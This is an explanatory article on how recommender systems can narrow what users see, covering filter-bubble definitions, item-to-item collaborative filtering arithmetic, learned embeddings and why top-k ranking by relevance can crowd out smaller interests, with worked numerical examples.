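# How recommender systems can narrow what people see: mechanisms, measurement and evidence

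## What recommender systems do and what "narrowing" means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (videos, posts, products, songs) for a particular user. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Amazon launched the first large, widely known online recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, while social media platforms adopted them only in the 2010s. They now select what appears on TikTok's main page, in YouTube's sidebar and in much of what people see on Instagram, X and Spotify. These services have far too many items to browse, so what the systems show strongly influences what people watch, read and buy.

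People worry that a system that keeps picking the items a person is most likely to click will show that person fewer and fewer kinds of items over months. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what researchers measure, and they have used the same name for quite different measures.

### From catalogue to screen

The large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. The system records what each user does. When the user opens the app, a fast, rough selection step cuts the catalogue down to hundreds of candidates, because scoring every item would take too long. A slower model then gives each candidate a relevance score, an estimate of how likely the user is to want the item or engage with it. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows those at the top. Engineers call this top-k ranking, where k is the number of places to fill. The system logs how the user responds and uses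 that log as training data for later rounds. This creates a feedback loop, because recommendations influence the behaviour used to train the system.

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, gives figures for this process for posts from accounts a user already follows. The system gathers those posts and removes any that break the rules. A lightweight model picks about 700, further models predict how the user will react, and about 500 posts receive a final relevance score and appear in order of that score. X (2026) says in the notes to its published code that the candidates for its "For You" feed include recent posts from followed accounts as well as posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which a similarity search finds across the whole platform. One model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, including a like, a reply,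 a repost and a block, and the post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities.

Exposure is what the system shows a user, and consumption is what the user clicks, watches, reads, hears or buys. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. A person's consumption can therefore look quite different from their feed.

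Sorting purely by score would fill a feed with posts from the one or two accounts a user had recently engaged with, so platforms add variety. X lowers the scores of posts by an author who already appears in the feed. Meta tries to give the Instagram feed a balanced mix of "content types", and Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* gives photo or video as its example of a content type. Neither measure guarantees a variety of topics, because ten different authors can all post photos and videos about the same football club.

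### Why clicks count for more than wishes

Platforms use engagement to choose which post to show someone partly because they can measure it for every post within seconds. A platform may want advertising revenue, contented users or people who come back next year, but those goals are little help in choosing a post because nobody has a good way to trace a single choice to its effect a year later. Engagement is also commercially useful because, as another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, session length and return visits measure attention that a company can sell to advertisers.

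Recommender systems rely on people's behavior more than their survey answers because behavior provides far more data. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves a record of responses to more than half a million of them, by the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question that the Chinese video company Kuaishou puts beneath some videos to ask whether viewers are satisfied with them. The question accompanies about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on it less than 2% of the time. That is fewer than one answer per ten thousand views, or at most about fifty answers for half a million videos.

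The system records most of this behaviour as positive engagement, meaning actions it treats as approval, such as clicks, long views, likes and purchases. The absence of a click is harder to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a user who never clicked on an item may dislike it or may never have seen it. This matters for narrowing because users can't show approval of a topic that never appears.

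Recommender systems also use negative signals. X gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, and Facebook offers a "Show less" button, though Meta describes its effect on the ranking score as temporary. Users also click, or avoid clicking, on purpose to steer their feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites this behaviour in arguing that the line between deliberate and incidental feedback has blurred, but it finds that researchers still usually treat incidental behaviour as positive feedback.

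Behaviour gives some indication of what people want, but the match is loose and depends on which behaviour a platform uses. When Li and colleagues compared viewers' behaviour with their stated satisfaction, viewers who answered "Dissatisfied" had engaged with that video less than they usually did, and viewers who answered "Satisfied" had engaged more. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, which led to widespread misleading thumbnails, and then switched to watch time. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that engagement data over-represent quick emotional reactions at the expense of considered ones.

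Asking people what they want would not necessarily prevent narrowing, because they may sincerely ask for more of the same. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for them. Ranking by stated preference reduced the angry and partisan material, but it also risked strengthening echo chambers.

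### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

The idea of narrowing predates current recommender systems. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, described the "Daily Me", a virtual newspaper made to fit one reader's tastes. His laboratory was already running an experimental version. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed the same idea in *Republic.com* (2001) and asked what would happen to public life if everyone filtered out all but their own interests. Sunstein was describing people who choose what to filter out, whereas recommender systems do much of that filtering for their users.

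In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser warned that companies were using software to infer people's interests from their past clicks and quietly give each person a separate world of information. The term became popular without a settled definition. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) return to the book and find that Pariser used it for several different concerns. He feared that people would lose the "chance encounters that bring insight and learning", that filters would harden people's opinions by showing them views they already held, and that stories about sex, power and gossip would crowd out the rest because people click on them first.

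These problems can occur separately. A feed full of celebrity gossip may not reinforce anyone's political views, and a feed that does reinforce a person's views may still include many writers they don't know.

Pariser's best-known demonstration is similarly loose. He asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution and compared two of the results pages. One gave prominent links to the uprising and the other gave none. The journalist Jacob Weisberg then tried a handful of political searches with five associates of differing views and found only minor differences. Both men compared different people's results, which can show that results vary between people but not that anyone's results have become narrower. Showing that would require comparing the same person's results at two different times, or with and without personalisation.

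### Three things that can narrow

Researchers who wanted to test Pariser's claim had to decide for themselves where to look. To find out what they decided, Albert and colleagues searched four databases for empirical studies of filter bubbles published up to the end of 2024. They found 626 distinct papers, judged 116 relevant, and analysed 40 of those closely in rounds of ten, stopping when new papers added no new ideas. They chose later rounds to fill gaps in the earlier ones, so the 40 papers show the range of meanings in use but give little indication of how common each is.

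Research on recommender systems uses "narrowing" in three main senses. Some studies look for a bubble in what the system shows, for example by measuring the spread of topics and political views in the recommendations on two news sites. Albert and colleagues call this the algorithmic exposure bubble. Other studies look for a user-behaviour-narrowing bubble in what users click and consume, and some find one while others do not. The third sense, a preference-reinforcement bubble, concerns what users want or believe, with existing tastes and opinions hardening or shifting over repeated rounds of recommendation. A single study may examine more than one of these.

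Each kind of narrowing can happen without the others, though narrow feeds may sometimes lead to narrow habits and then to narrow tastes. The table illustrates this with Ines, an invented video app user who likes cooking, cycling and local history. It gives the share of cooking in what the app shows her, in what she watches from any source, and in what she would pick if asked.

| | Shown | Watched | Wanted |
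|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only exposure narrows | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Only behaviour narrows | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Only preferences change | 40% | 40% | 90% |

Suppose the app treats two weeks of holiday baking as a lasting interest and fills her feed with recipes. She scrolls past most of them and searches for her cycling and history videos, so only her exposure has narrowed. Or suppose the feed stays mixed, but a new job leaves her twenty minutes an evening, which she spends looking for dinner ideas. Only her behaviour has narrowed, since she misses the other videos and means to return to them. In the last row, her feed stays the same, and so does her viewing, because she lets the app play whatever comes next. Her interests have narrowed, though, because one gifted cook has made cooking the only one she would now mind losing.

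A researcher who saw only her feed would report narrowing in the first case and miss the other two. A researcher who saw only her viewing history would report it in the second case, even though the recommender had done nothing. The term "narrowing", meaning a fall over time in the range of topics or items, therefore needs a qualifier to show whether the fall is in exposure or in consumption. Convergence is a more specific outcome, in which a user's recommendations settle on a small, stable set of topics.

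### Who does the selecting

A filter bubble, in the strict sense, forms when personalisation narrows what a user sees. The system selects the content, and the user may not know it. In selective exposure, people make the selection themselves, for example by choosing a newspaper that agrees with them. An echo chamber is a group of like-minded people who hear their own views repeated by each other. It can form without a ranking system, such as in a private chat group.

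*Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) treats "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" as two academic fields' names for one phenomenon. The outcomes can look identical from outside, and on a real platform the causes mix, because the system learns from the user's own selections. Still, Albert and colleagues seem right to insist on the difference in mechanism, because it affects which remedies might work. Changing the ranking should help if the ranking causes the narrowing, but if the user causes it, a wider feed may only add items that the user ignores.

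### One person's range and everybody's

All of this concerns the range within one person's feed or habits, which researchers call individual diversity. Collective diversity is how evenly all users together spread their attention over the catalogue, and it can fall while individual diversity rises, or the reverse.

Suppose four listeners have a catalogue of eight albums. Each listener plays two albums twice, and no two listeners share an album, so every album gets two plays. A recommender then suggests the same four albums to everyone, and each listener now plays each of those four once. Each listener hears four albums instead of two, but those four albums now get all sixteen plays and the other four get none. The listeners' choices have also become identical, which is an extreme case of homogenisation, in which different users' consumption grows more alike.

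Suppose a news site has eight sections and four readers, who each read one article in each of the same four sections. The site then starts recommending articles to match each reader's separate interests. Each reader ends up reading two articles in each of two sections, and no two readers share a section. Each now reads half as many sections as before, but as a group they read all eight instead of four.

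*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) simulated shoppers with and without recommendations and measured how unequally sales fell across products, on a scale where 0 means equal sales and values near 1 mean that a few products take nearly everything. The figure was 0.72 without a recommender and 0.81 with a standard one that recommended what similar customers had bought. With a version that gave popular products less weight, it was 0.74. Each shopper then bought more distinct products than without a recommender, even though sales overall were slightly more concentrated. When shoppers instead saw a list of the five best sellers, the figure was 0.85, so both recommenders spread sales out compared with that list.

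Some researchers include differences between people in their definition of a filter bubble. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) defines the filter bubble effect as the variation between users' average consumption divided by the variation within a typical user's consumption. If the variation between users is 4 and the variation within each is 1, the effect is 4. If everyone then drifts towards the same blockbusters and the variation between users drops to 1, the effect also drops to 1, though each person's consumption is as narrow as before. The paper's simulations produced a similar result. Recommendations based on past consumption weakened the "filter bubble" mainly by making users more alike, with little change in any individual's range. A reader concerned about Pariser's lost discoveries could mistake this weaker effect for a sign that individuals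 were seeing a wider range of things.

Whether recommendations seem to widen or narrow a user's consumption can depend on whether it is compared with that of less reliant users or with the same user's past. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real records from Amazon and the music service Last.fm, and varied how often users followed recommendations. They measured individual diversity by how evenly each user spread their consumption over the items they had used, rather than by topic. In the music data, users who relied more on recommendations ended the two years with more diverse listening than those who relied on them less. But when the researchers held reliance fixed and tracked the same users month by month, individual diversity fell in both the music and the shopping data. They report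 this fall at every level of reliance, and their levels started at zero, where users ignored the recommender. A decline over time is therefore not enough on its own to show that the recommender caused it.

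## How past clicks become relevance scores

A recommender system calculates an item's relevance score from what people clicked, watched or bought before. The easiest method to follow by hand is item-to-item collaborative filtering, which takes the items in a user's history and recommends others that many of the same people have used. Amazon built it in the late 1990s, YouTube was using a version by 2010, and Alibaba still runs one on the homepage of its shopping site Taobao. With this method's arithmetic, a topic that fills most of a user's history can outscore a smaller topic, even when the system has found a closer match for the smaller one.

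### Finding related items

Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, explain why Amazon chose to compare products rather than customers. The company had more than 29 million customers and several million products, and many uses of the system needed results within half a second. Older methods searched for customers with similar tastes while the user waited, which took longer as the number of customers grew. Amazon compared products ahead of time and stored the results, so it only had to look them up when a customer visited.

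The comparison starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the user bought, watched or clicked the item, and 0 if there is no record of that. This invented example has five viewers and four videos.

| | Sourdough | Croissants | Chess openings | Chess endgames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
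| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eva | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two videos are similar if their columns overlap. A common measure treats each column as an arrow in a space with one dimension per user and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. When the table holds only 1s and 0s, the cosine for items i and j is

n(i, j) / √(n(i) × n(j))

where n(i, j) is the number of people who used both items, and n(i) and n(j) are the numbers who used each. The result is 0 when the items share no users and 1 when exactly the same people used both.

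Four people watched the sourdough video, four watched the croissant video and three watched both, so the similarity is 3/√16, or 0.75. Sourdough and chess openings share no viewers and get 0. Croissants and chess openings get 0.5 because Eva watched both. The two chess videos get 1, the highest possible value, based only on Eva's viewing. The calculation uses only who watched each video, so the baking videos count as related because they share viewers, not because they are both about baking.

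Most pairs of products have no customers in common, so comparing every pair would waste a lot of computing time. For each product, Amazon's program records what else the customers who bought it have bought. It then computes similarities only for the pairs it has recorded.

### Correcting for popular items

Some items appear alongside almost everything because almost everyone has used them. Deshpande and Karypis (2004), in *Item-Based Top-N Recommendation Algorithms*, tested a correction for this. They start with the share of item i's users who also used item j, which favours hits, and divide it by n(j) raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

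n(i, j) / (n(i) × n(j)^α)

Suppose 100 people watched a chess video. Sixty of them also watched a hit song that has 10,000 viewers, and thirty watched a second chess video that has 100 viewers. With α at 0, there is no correction for popularity, and the song scores 0.6 against 0.3 for the second chess video. With α at 0.5, the song scores 0.006 and the second chess video scores 0.03, five times as high. With α at 1, the second chess video scores fifty times as high as the song. Deshpande and Karypis found that the best setting varied from one dataset to another. The cosine includes a similar correction, since it ranks candidates for any given starting item in the same order as α = 0.5.

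They also gave less weight to customers who buy a lot, which improved recommendations. If one person bought two items among seven purchases and another bought the same two among fifty-two, the first person's record may be better evidence that the items are related. People with few purchases tend to concentrate on certain kinds of product, so the adjustment probably also keeps each item's list of related items closer to one topic.

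The system then stores only the k most similar items for each item. Lists of 10 to 30 items worked well in the tests, and longer ones added little or nothing.

These corrections adjust for an item's popularity across the whole platform, but not for the balance of topics in one person's history. That balance affects the calculation only when the system uses the stored lists to make recommendations.

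### Why systems add similarities up

When a user arrives, the system looks up the stored list for every item in that person's history and removes anything the user already has. A candidate may appear on several of the lists, with a similarity value on each. Deshpande and Karypis write that its score is "nothing more than the sum of these similarities".

A sum is a slightly odd choice, because a service with star ratings would more naturally use an average. Suppose a user gave three baking videos two stars each and one chess video five stars. To predict the user's rating of a new video, the system can average the old ratings, giving more weight to the videos most like the new one. It then predicts 2 stars for a new baking video and 5 for a new chess video. The low ratings reduce the prediction for new baking videos, and the number of baking videos the user rated makes no difference.

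With clicks, this method breaks down. Because a missing click is ambiguous, the usable history consists of positive responses, each recorded as 1. If a candidate has similarities s₁, s₂ and s₃ to three items in the history, its weighted average is

(s₁ × 1 + s₂ × 1 + s₃ × 1) / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) = 1

The average is exactly 1 for every candidate that resembles anything in the user's history, whether it closely resembles ten past items or faintly resembles one. Because the average can't rank these candidates, the system uses the sum instead, which grows with every related item the user has clicked.

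Recording each response as a 1 also hides how much the user liked the item. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared the company's reliance on clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly landed on its channel. Counting only long views would remove many of these accidental responses, but the system would still add up the remaining views.

### Three baking videos and one chess video

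Suppose Omar has watched three baking videos and one chess video, and that baking and chess videos have no similarity to each other. A new baking video has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the three he watched, and these add up to a score of 1.5. The best new chess video has a higher similarity, 0.6, to the one chess video he watched, but it scores only 0.6 because there are no other similarities to add. Any new baking video with an average similarity above 0.2 to the three he watched will score higher, because three times 0.2 is 0.6.

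If Omar watches another baking video that is just as similar to the candidate, the candidate's score rises from 1.5 to 2.0. The table extends this calculation to ten baking videos.

| Baking videos watched | Score of the baking candidate | Score of the best chess candidate | Average similarity above which baking wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

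With only one chess video in Omar's history, no other chess video can reach the original baking score of 1.5. A cosine never exceeds 1, so even a video with exactly the same audience as the one he watched would score only 1.0. He would have to watch more chess to change this. With three chess videos in his history, a candidate with a similarity of 0.6 to each would score 1.8.

Omar's relevance scores are therefore skewed towards baking. Many moderately related baking videos may rank above the best chess video, in which case he will see chess only if the top-k ranking is long enough to include it.

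The size of the skew depends on how closely related the items in a topic are. A topic gains most from its size when the same people watch all of it. If Omar's baking videos had been about sourdough, wedding cakes and oven repair, a new sourdough video might be related only to the first. It would then score 0.5 and rank below chess.

A system could avoid the effect by scoring each candidate only on its closest match in the history, which would put chess ahead by 0.6 to 0.5. But this would discard useful information. Three baking videos and one chess video are some evidence that Omar would rather see baking tonight, and he may have clicked the chess video by mistake. Summing the similarities is misleading only if it exaggerates the difference in his interest, and we can't tell from the similarities alone whether it does.

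Deshpande and Karypis also adjusted for rarely bought items, which can have very high similarities to each other, as Eva's two chess videos do, and can then sway the recommendations too much. They scaled each item's stored similarities to add up to 1, and this improved the recommendations in every experiment. With this scaling, the three baking videos in Omar's history would contribute three points in total, and the one chess video would contribute one. If each video's list held twenty equally similar videos, a baking video on all three baking lists would score 0.15 and a video on the chess list would score 0.05. The scaling removes an advantage that a niche hobby might have had from its high similarities, but the larger topic still benefits from having more videos in the history.

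### Co-viewing at YouTube

*The YouTube video recommendation system*, which Google engineers presented at a conference in 2010, describes a similar method for video and cites Deshpande and Karypis. Linden (2011), in *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, quotes its main passages. Many YouTube videos had poor descriptions or none, so the engineers relied on co-viewing, treating two videos as related if people tended to watch both. For each user, the system gathered videos related to those the person had watched, liked, marked as a favourite or added to a playlist. It ranked them by video quality and the user's tastes, and then filtered the list "to further increase diversity".

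These recommendations accounted for about 60% of video clicks from the home page and performed at 207% of the level of a page of most-viewed videos. The engineers relied mainly on measures such as click-through rate and session length, which can improve whether a user's range of topics grows or shrinks.

Linden had helped design Amazon's method, so he was not a neutral observer. One of his readers objected that YouTube scored related videos by association rules instead of the cosine. Linden replied that the core was the same, with a different similarity measure and a larger reordering step at the end. The dispute matters little for Omar's case because both measures depend on how many people used the two items.

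Co-viewing works badly for a video that few people have seen yet. *Up Next*, a later Google paper, added a description of each video's topics to the co-viewing data and tested the combination on live YouTube traffic. The suggestions improved significantly, especially for news and other fresh material with a lot of topical content. A system that uses topics can relate a new baking video to one in Omar's history before anyone has watched both. This helps new videos reach viewers, but it could also add more candidates from a user's largest topic.

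### Item-to-item filtering in 2026

Platforms still use the method, mostly to choose candidates for a more elaborate model to score. Jiang (2026), in *Efficient Swing Computation for Retrieval in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, calls it "arguably one of the most popular and widely deployed retrieval strategies" and lists uses at Alibaba, Kuaishou and the shopping platform Shopee. These companies use a similarity measure called Swing. For every pair of users who both used items i and j, Swing counts the items the two users have in common and adds 1/(α + that count) to the similarity between i and j, where α is a constant, usually 1. Two people who share only these two items add 1/3, while two who share 99 items add 1/100, because an overlap between people who otherwise have little in common is better evidence that the items are related.

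*PI2I* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Alibaba now runs for all users in the "Guess You Like" section of Taobao's homepage. Traditional systems often keep about 50 related items for each item, but this one keeps 1,250. When a user clicks on something, the system collects the items related to everything in their recent history, which can come to tens of thousands of products. A learned model then scores each candidate based on the user, the candidate itself and the past items that led to it. In a 15-day test on 5% of Taobao's traffic, the new method supplied 31.70% of what users saw. A deep-learning method called DM++ supplied 26.00%, and the plain Swing table still supplied 10.59%.

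The learned model can give some past clicks more weight than others, which a plain sum doesn't do. On Taobao, a user's latest click was about six times as likely to lead to the next one as a click a hundred places back. The pattern varied between people, and some returned to things they had bought a month before. A model that learns these patterns could let Omar's chess video from this morning outweigh baking videos from last month. It could also let a short burst of watching baking videos dominate for a while.

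The stored lists still limit what this model can find. In about 15% of cases on Taobao, the next product a user clicked was not on any of the lists for that user's past items. Wang and colleagues discard those cases in training, so the model learns nothing from the clicks that depart most from a user's history. Other parts of the system have to supply such products.

### Does the skew carry over to learned vectors?

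Many newer systems represent each item as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that items that appeal to the same users have similar vectors. The system also represents each user as a vector, and it scores a candidate item by multiplying the user's and item's vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. YouTube's first well-known neural network for recommendation built the user's vector by averaging the vectors of videos the user had watched and passing the average through several more layers.

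Without those further layers, an average gives the same ranking as Amazon's sum. Omar's vector would be the sum of his four video vectors divided by four. With the same similarities as before, the baking candidate scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 0.375, and the chess candidate scores 0.6/4, or 0.15. Baking still leads by 2.5 to 1 because the system divides both scores by the length of Omar's history. The earlier average, which gave every candidate 1, instead divided each score by the candidate's own similarities. *Deep Item-based Collaborative Filtering for Top-N Recommendation* (2018) uses a setting that can be adjusted between a sum and an average. In that model, as in YouTube's, later layers process the result and may strengthen or weaken the skew.

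Some designers deliberately let the number of matching items in a user's history affect a candidate's score. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, describe a model for Alibaba's advertisements that compares each candidate with every item in the user's history and gives the relevant items more weight. Models of this type usually force the weights to add up to 1, so a candidate that matches nine past purchases gets no more total weight than one that matches a single purchase. Zhou and colleagues removed that constraint to preserve the strength of a user's interests. They give the hypothetical example of a shopper whose history is 90% clothes and 10% electronics, for whom a T-shirt may produce a stronger signal than a phone. In a live test in 2017, the model raised click-through rates by up to 10% over its predecessor, but it also differed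 in several other ways, so the test doesn't show how much removing the constraint contributed.

Meta's HSTU, a newer model that learns from long sequences of user actions, is based on the same reasoning. According to *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), the number of past interactions related to an item indicates the intensity of a user's engagement, and this intensity is hard to recover once the weights must add up to 1.

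Other companies try to protect smaller interests by giving each user several vectors, perhaps one for baking and one for chess. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MIMA*, report from Alibaba's international business that these vectors often end up nearly the same. Ordinary training takes one clicked item at a time and adjusts whichever vector already fits it best. The dominant vector therefore gets most of the updates and drifts towards an average of everything the user likes, while the others get little training. Mao and colleagues instead take all the items a user clicked on one page and assign each to a different vector. This method outperformed earlier ones on four datasets and improved business results in a live test.

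Separate vectors would give Omar's chess interest its own search, but the system must still merge the results into one list. Mao and colleagues adjust each match score by the estimated probability that the user is pursuing that interest. Suppose a system multiplied each match score by this probability and took the probabilities directly from Omar's history, with 0.75 for baking and 0.25 for chess. His scores would be 0.375 and 0.15, the same as with a single average. The separate search ensures that chess videos are among the candidates, but the ranking can still favor baking.

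The newest designs use one model both to find candidates and to rank them. Each item has a short code, and the model writes out the code of the next item piece by piece, keeping only the most probable beginnings as it goes. The probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of all the items that share it. *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can therefore drop an item that is more probable than some of the items it keeps. For example, if baking videos shared a beginning, many moderately probable ones could together displace a chess video that was more probable than any of them.

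Huang and colleagues tested this for unpopular items, the least-used 80% of the catalogue, which may or may not belong to a user's smaller interests. When a user next chose one of these items, it was among the model's 50 candidates only 5% to 12% of the time. To improve this, they added up how many people had used each unpopular item together with each item in the user's history. They gave the model the 25 items with the highest totals as extra candidates and used similar counts to adjust the ranking. The chance that the unpopular item a user chose next reached the top ten rose by 2.5 to 13.3 percentage points. The extra places still go to the items with the highest totals, so most of Omar's would probably go to little-known baking videos.

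## Why ranking by relevance can leave out smaller interests

Omar's best chess candidate scored below his baking candidate partly because he had watched fewer chess videos. Even if engineers corrected such distortions so that his scores matched his interests exactly, a top-k ranking could still show him only baking videos.

In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), Steck, who worked at Netflix, illustrates this problem with a film service user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. The system has to recommend ten more. Its designers have held back some of the films the user watched, and they measure the system's accuracy by how well its list predicts those films. For simplicity, every film is either romance or action, never both.

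### Why the best guess is always romance

At first, the system knows the user's genre shares and nothing about individual films. If it always guesses romance, it will be right 70% of the time. If it guesses at random, with romance 70% of the time and action 30%, it will be right when guess and choice are both romance (0.7 × 0.7) or both action (0.3 × 0.3), which comes to 58%. For any share r of romance guesses, the accuracy is

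0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r

Expected accuracy rises steadily with r, so each action film in the list lowers it. By the same reasoning, a user who had watched 51 romances and 49 action films would get only romances.

A real system has more information than this, so Steck added a probability for each film. The chance that the user watches a particular romance is the chance of choosing romance at all, 0.7, multiplied by the chance of picking that film from among the romances. Some romances are much less popular than others, so the top action film should eventually rank above them. From MovieLens 20M, a public collection of film ratings, Steck estimated that viewers are about 2.1 times as likely to pick the top film in a genre as the tenth. But this user favours romance by 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. The tenth romance therefore still ranks above the top action film, because the user is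 2.33/2.1, or about 1.11, times as likely to watch it.

Suppose the top film in each genre has a 4.2% chance of being chosen within its genre, and the tenth has a 2.0% chance. The tenth romance film scores 0.7 × 2.0%, or 1.4%. The top action film scores only 0.3 × 4.2%, or 1.26%, so romance films take all ten places.

The top action film only narrowly misses the ten-film list, and the gap depends on Steck's assumption that the top films in the two genres are equally popular within them. The action film would take tenth place if it were 12% more popular within its genre than the top romance is within its own, or if the user had watched 67 romances and 33 action films. Even then, the list would have nine romances and one action film, which is far from the user's own proportions. A longer list would help more, because it would reach less popular romances.

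### The same probabilities can give a balanced list

Ranking by relevance can leave out smaller interests even when the model's probabilities are correct. Steck shows this with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model in which a person first picks a genre and then a film within it. If users choose films this way and the model has learned their habits perfectly, the system can build a list by imitating them. For each place in the list, it draws a genre at random, with a 70% chance of romance, and then draws a film from that genre.

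Lists made this way contain seven romances and three action films on average. About 27% of them would have exactly that split, and about 3% would have no action films. Ranking uses only the order of the same probabilities, so it discards the information about how large the smaller interest is. But ranking is more accurate than sampling, which sometimes puts an unlikely film near the top.

Steck's argument doesn't depend on genre labels, and it applies equally when a system learns its own hidden topics from behaviour.

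### What happened with real viewing records

Steck tested whether smaller interests disappear in practice. He counted MovieLens ratings of four stars or more as plays, which gave him about 10 million plays by 140,000 users. He trained a matrix factorisation model, which learns a vector for each user and each film, and tuned it for accuracy. He then compared the genres in each user's top 50 recommendations with those in that user's history.

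Some users' recommendations matched their viewing history much better than others'. For the tenth of users with the worst match, documentaries made up about 3% of what they had watched, equivalent to one or two films in a list of fifty, but their lists contained almost none. Musicals and Westerns were also severely under-represented, while action, adventure and science fiction were mostly over-represented.

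Steck selected these users for their poor match, so they show how bad the problem can get but are weak evidence about a typical user. The experiment also does not separate two possible causes. Ranking may have pushed out documentaries that the model scored correctly, or the model may have scored them too low.

The choice of model matters. *Crank up the volume* (Lin, Mobasher and colleagues, 2019) compared several algorithms on the same MovieLens data from 1,259 users. Action made up 67.5% of the action and romance films these users had rated. Item-to-item and user-to-user collaborative filtering both raised the action share in the recommendations. A weighted matrix factorisation model, the general kind that Steck used, kept the share about the same, and two other matrix factorisation models lowered it.

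Two of these models lowered the action share, although all of them should have raised it if ranking always favoured the larger interest. But those two were also the least accurate, scoring about 0.2 on a measure of ranking quality where the item-to-item method scored 0.52, so they are weak evidence that an accurate ranking preserves the balance between interests. The weighted model's result is stronger evidence because it was nearly as accurate as the item-to-item method. However, Lin and colleagues pooled the recommendations of many users, and the pooled share can stay at two-thirds action even if some users get only action and others get only romance.

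Lin and colleagues also found that the item-to-item method recommended more action than romance to women, although the women in the data had rated the two genres almost equally. They suggest that this happened because men, who preferred action, outnumbered women by 981 to 278. In this case other people's tastes displaced a user's interest, whereas in Steck's example the user's own preference for romance displaces action films.

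### Judging each item on its own

Search engine researchers had met this problem decades earlier. Their standard rule, the probability ranking principle, ranks documents by how likely each is to be relevant. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the rule is sound only under certain assumptions. He thought the main difficulty was that it scores each document independently of the rest.

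*Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013) gives an example. Two-thirds of the people who type a query want any one of nine similar documents, and the other third want only a tenth document. Ranking by relevance puts the tenth document last because it has a one-third chance of being relevant, while each of the others has a two-thirds chance. On average, people then find what they want at position 4. Moving the tenth document to second place lowers the average to 1.33, and the majority loses nothing because the first result already satisfies them.

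Measuring success by averages can hide this failure. In *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025) consider a list of two results, where 51% of users want one thing and 49% want another. The average relevance is 0.51 if both results serve the majority and 0.50 if each group gets one. The list with the higher average has nothing relevant for 49% of users. The three researchers also prove that some measures designed to reward diversity have the same flaw. These measures calculate relevance separately for each group and weight the groups by size, which for simple measures of relevance gives the ordinary average.

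### When the user watches only one film

Researchers often describe accuracy and diversity as a trade-off, in which a more varied list must contain fewer of the items a user is likely to want. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) attributes this conflict to standard accuracy measures, which give credit for every good item in a list although people usually use only a few.

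In this model, the user from Steck's example wants only one genre each evening, romance with probability 0.7 or action with probability 0.3. A film from the other genre is worth nothing that evening, while the value of a film from the right genre varies at random. The system has the distribution of these values but can't predict which films will have high ones.

If the user benefits from every film in the list, the system should add up the films' expected values. If a film in the right genre has an average value of 1, each romance adds 0.7 and each action film adds 0.3. Ten romances are worth 7.0 in total, while seven romances and three action films are worth 5.8, which matches Steck's 70% and 58%. The best list therefore contains only romances.

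If the user watches only the best film in the list, a second romance helps only if it is better than the first. Peng and colleagues give the films' values an exponential distribution, in which most films are fairly ordinary and a few are much better. The nth romance has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. If it is, under this distribution it beats the previous best by 1 on average, however good the previous best was. The nth romance therefore adds an average of 1/n on a romance evening and 0.7/n across all evenings. The nth action film adds 0.3/n across all evenings.

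| Film number within its genre | Gain from a romance | Gain from an action film |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.117 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| 8 | 0.088 | 0.038 |

The ten largest gains in the table come from the first seven romances and the first three action films. An eighth romance would add 0.088, less than the 0.100 from the third action film. The first action film ranks third because it adds more than a third romance would.

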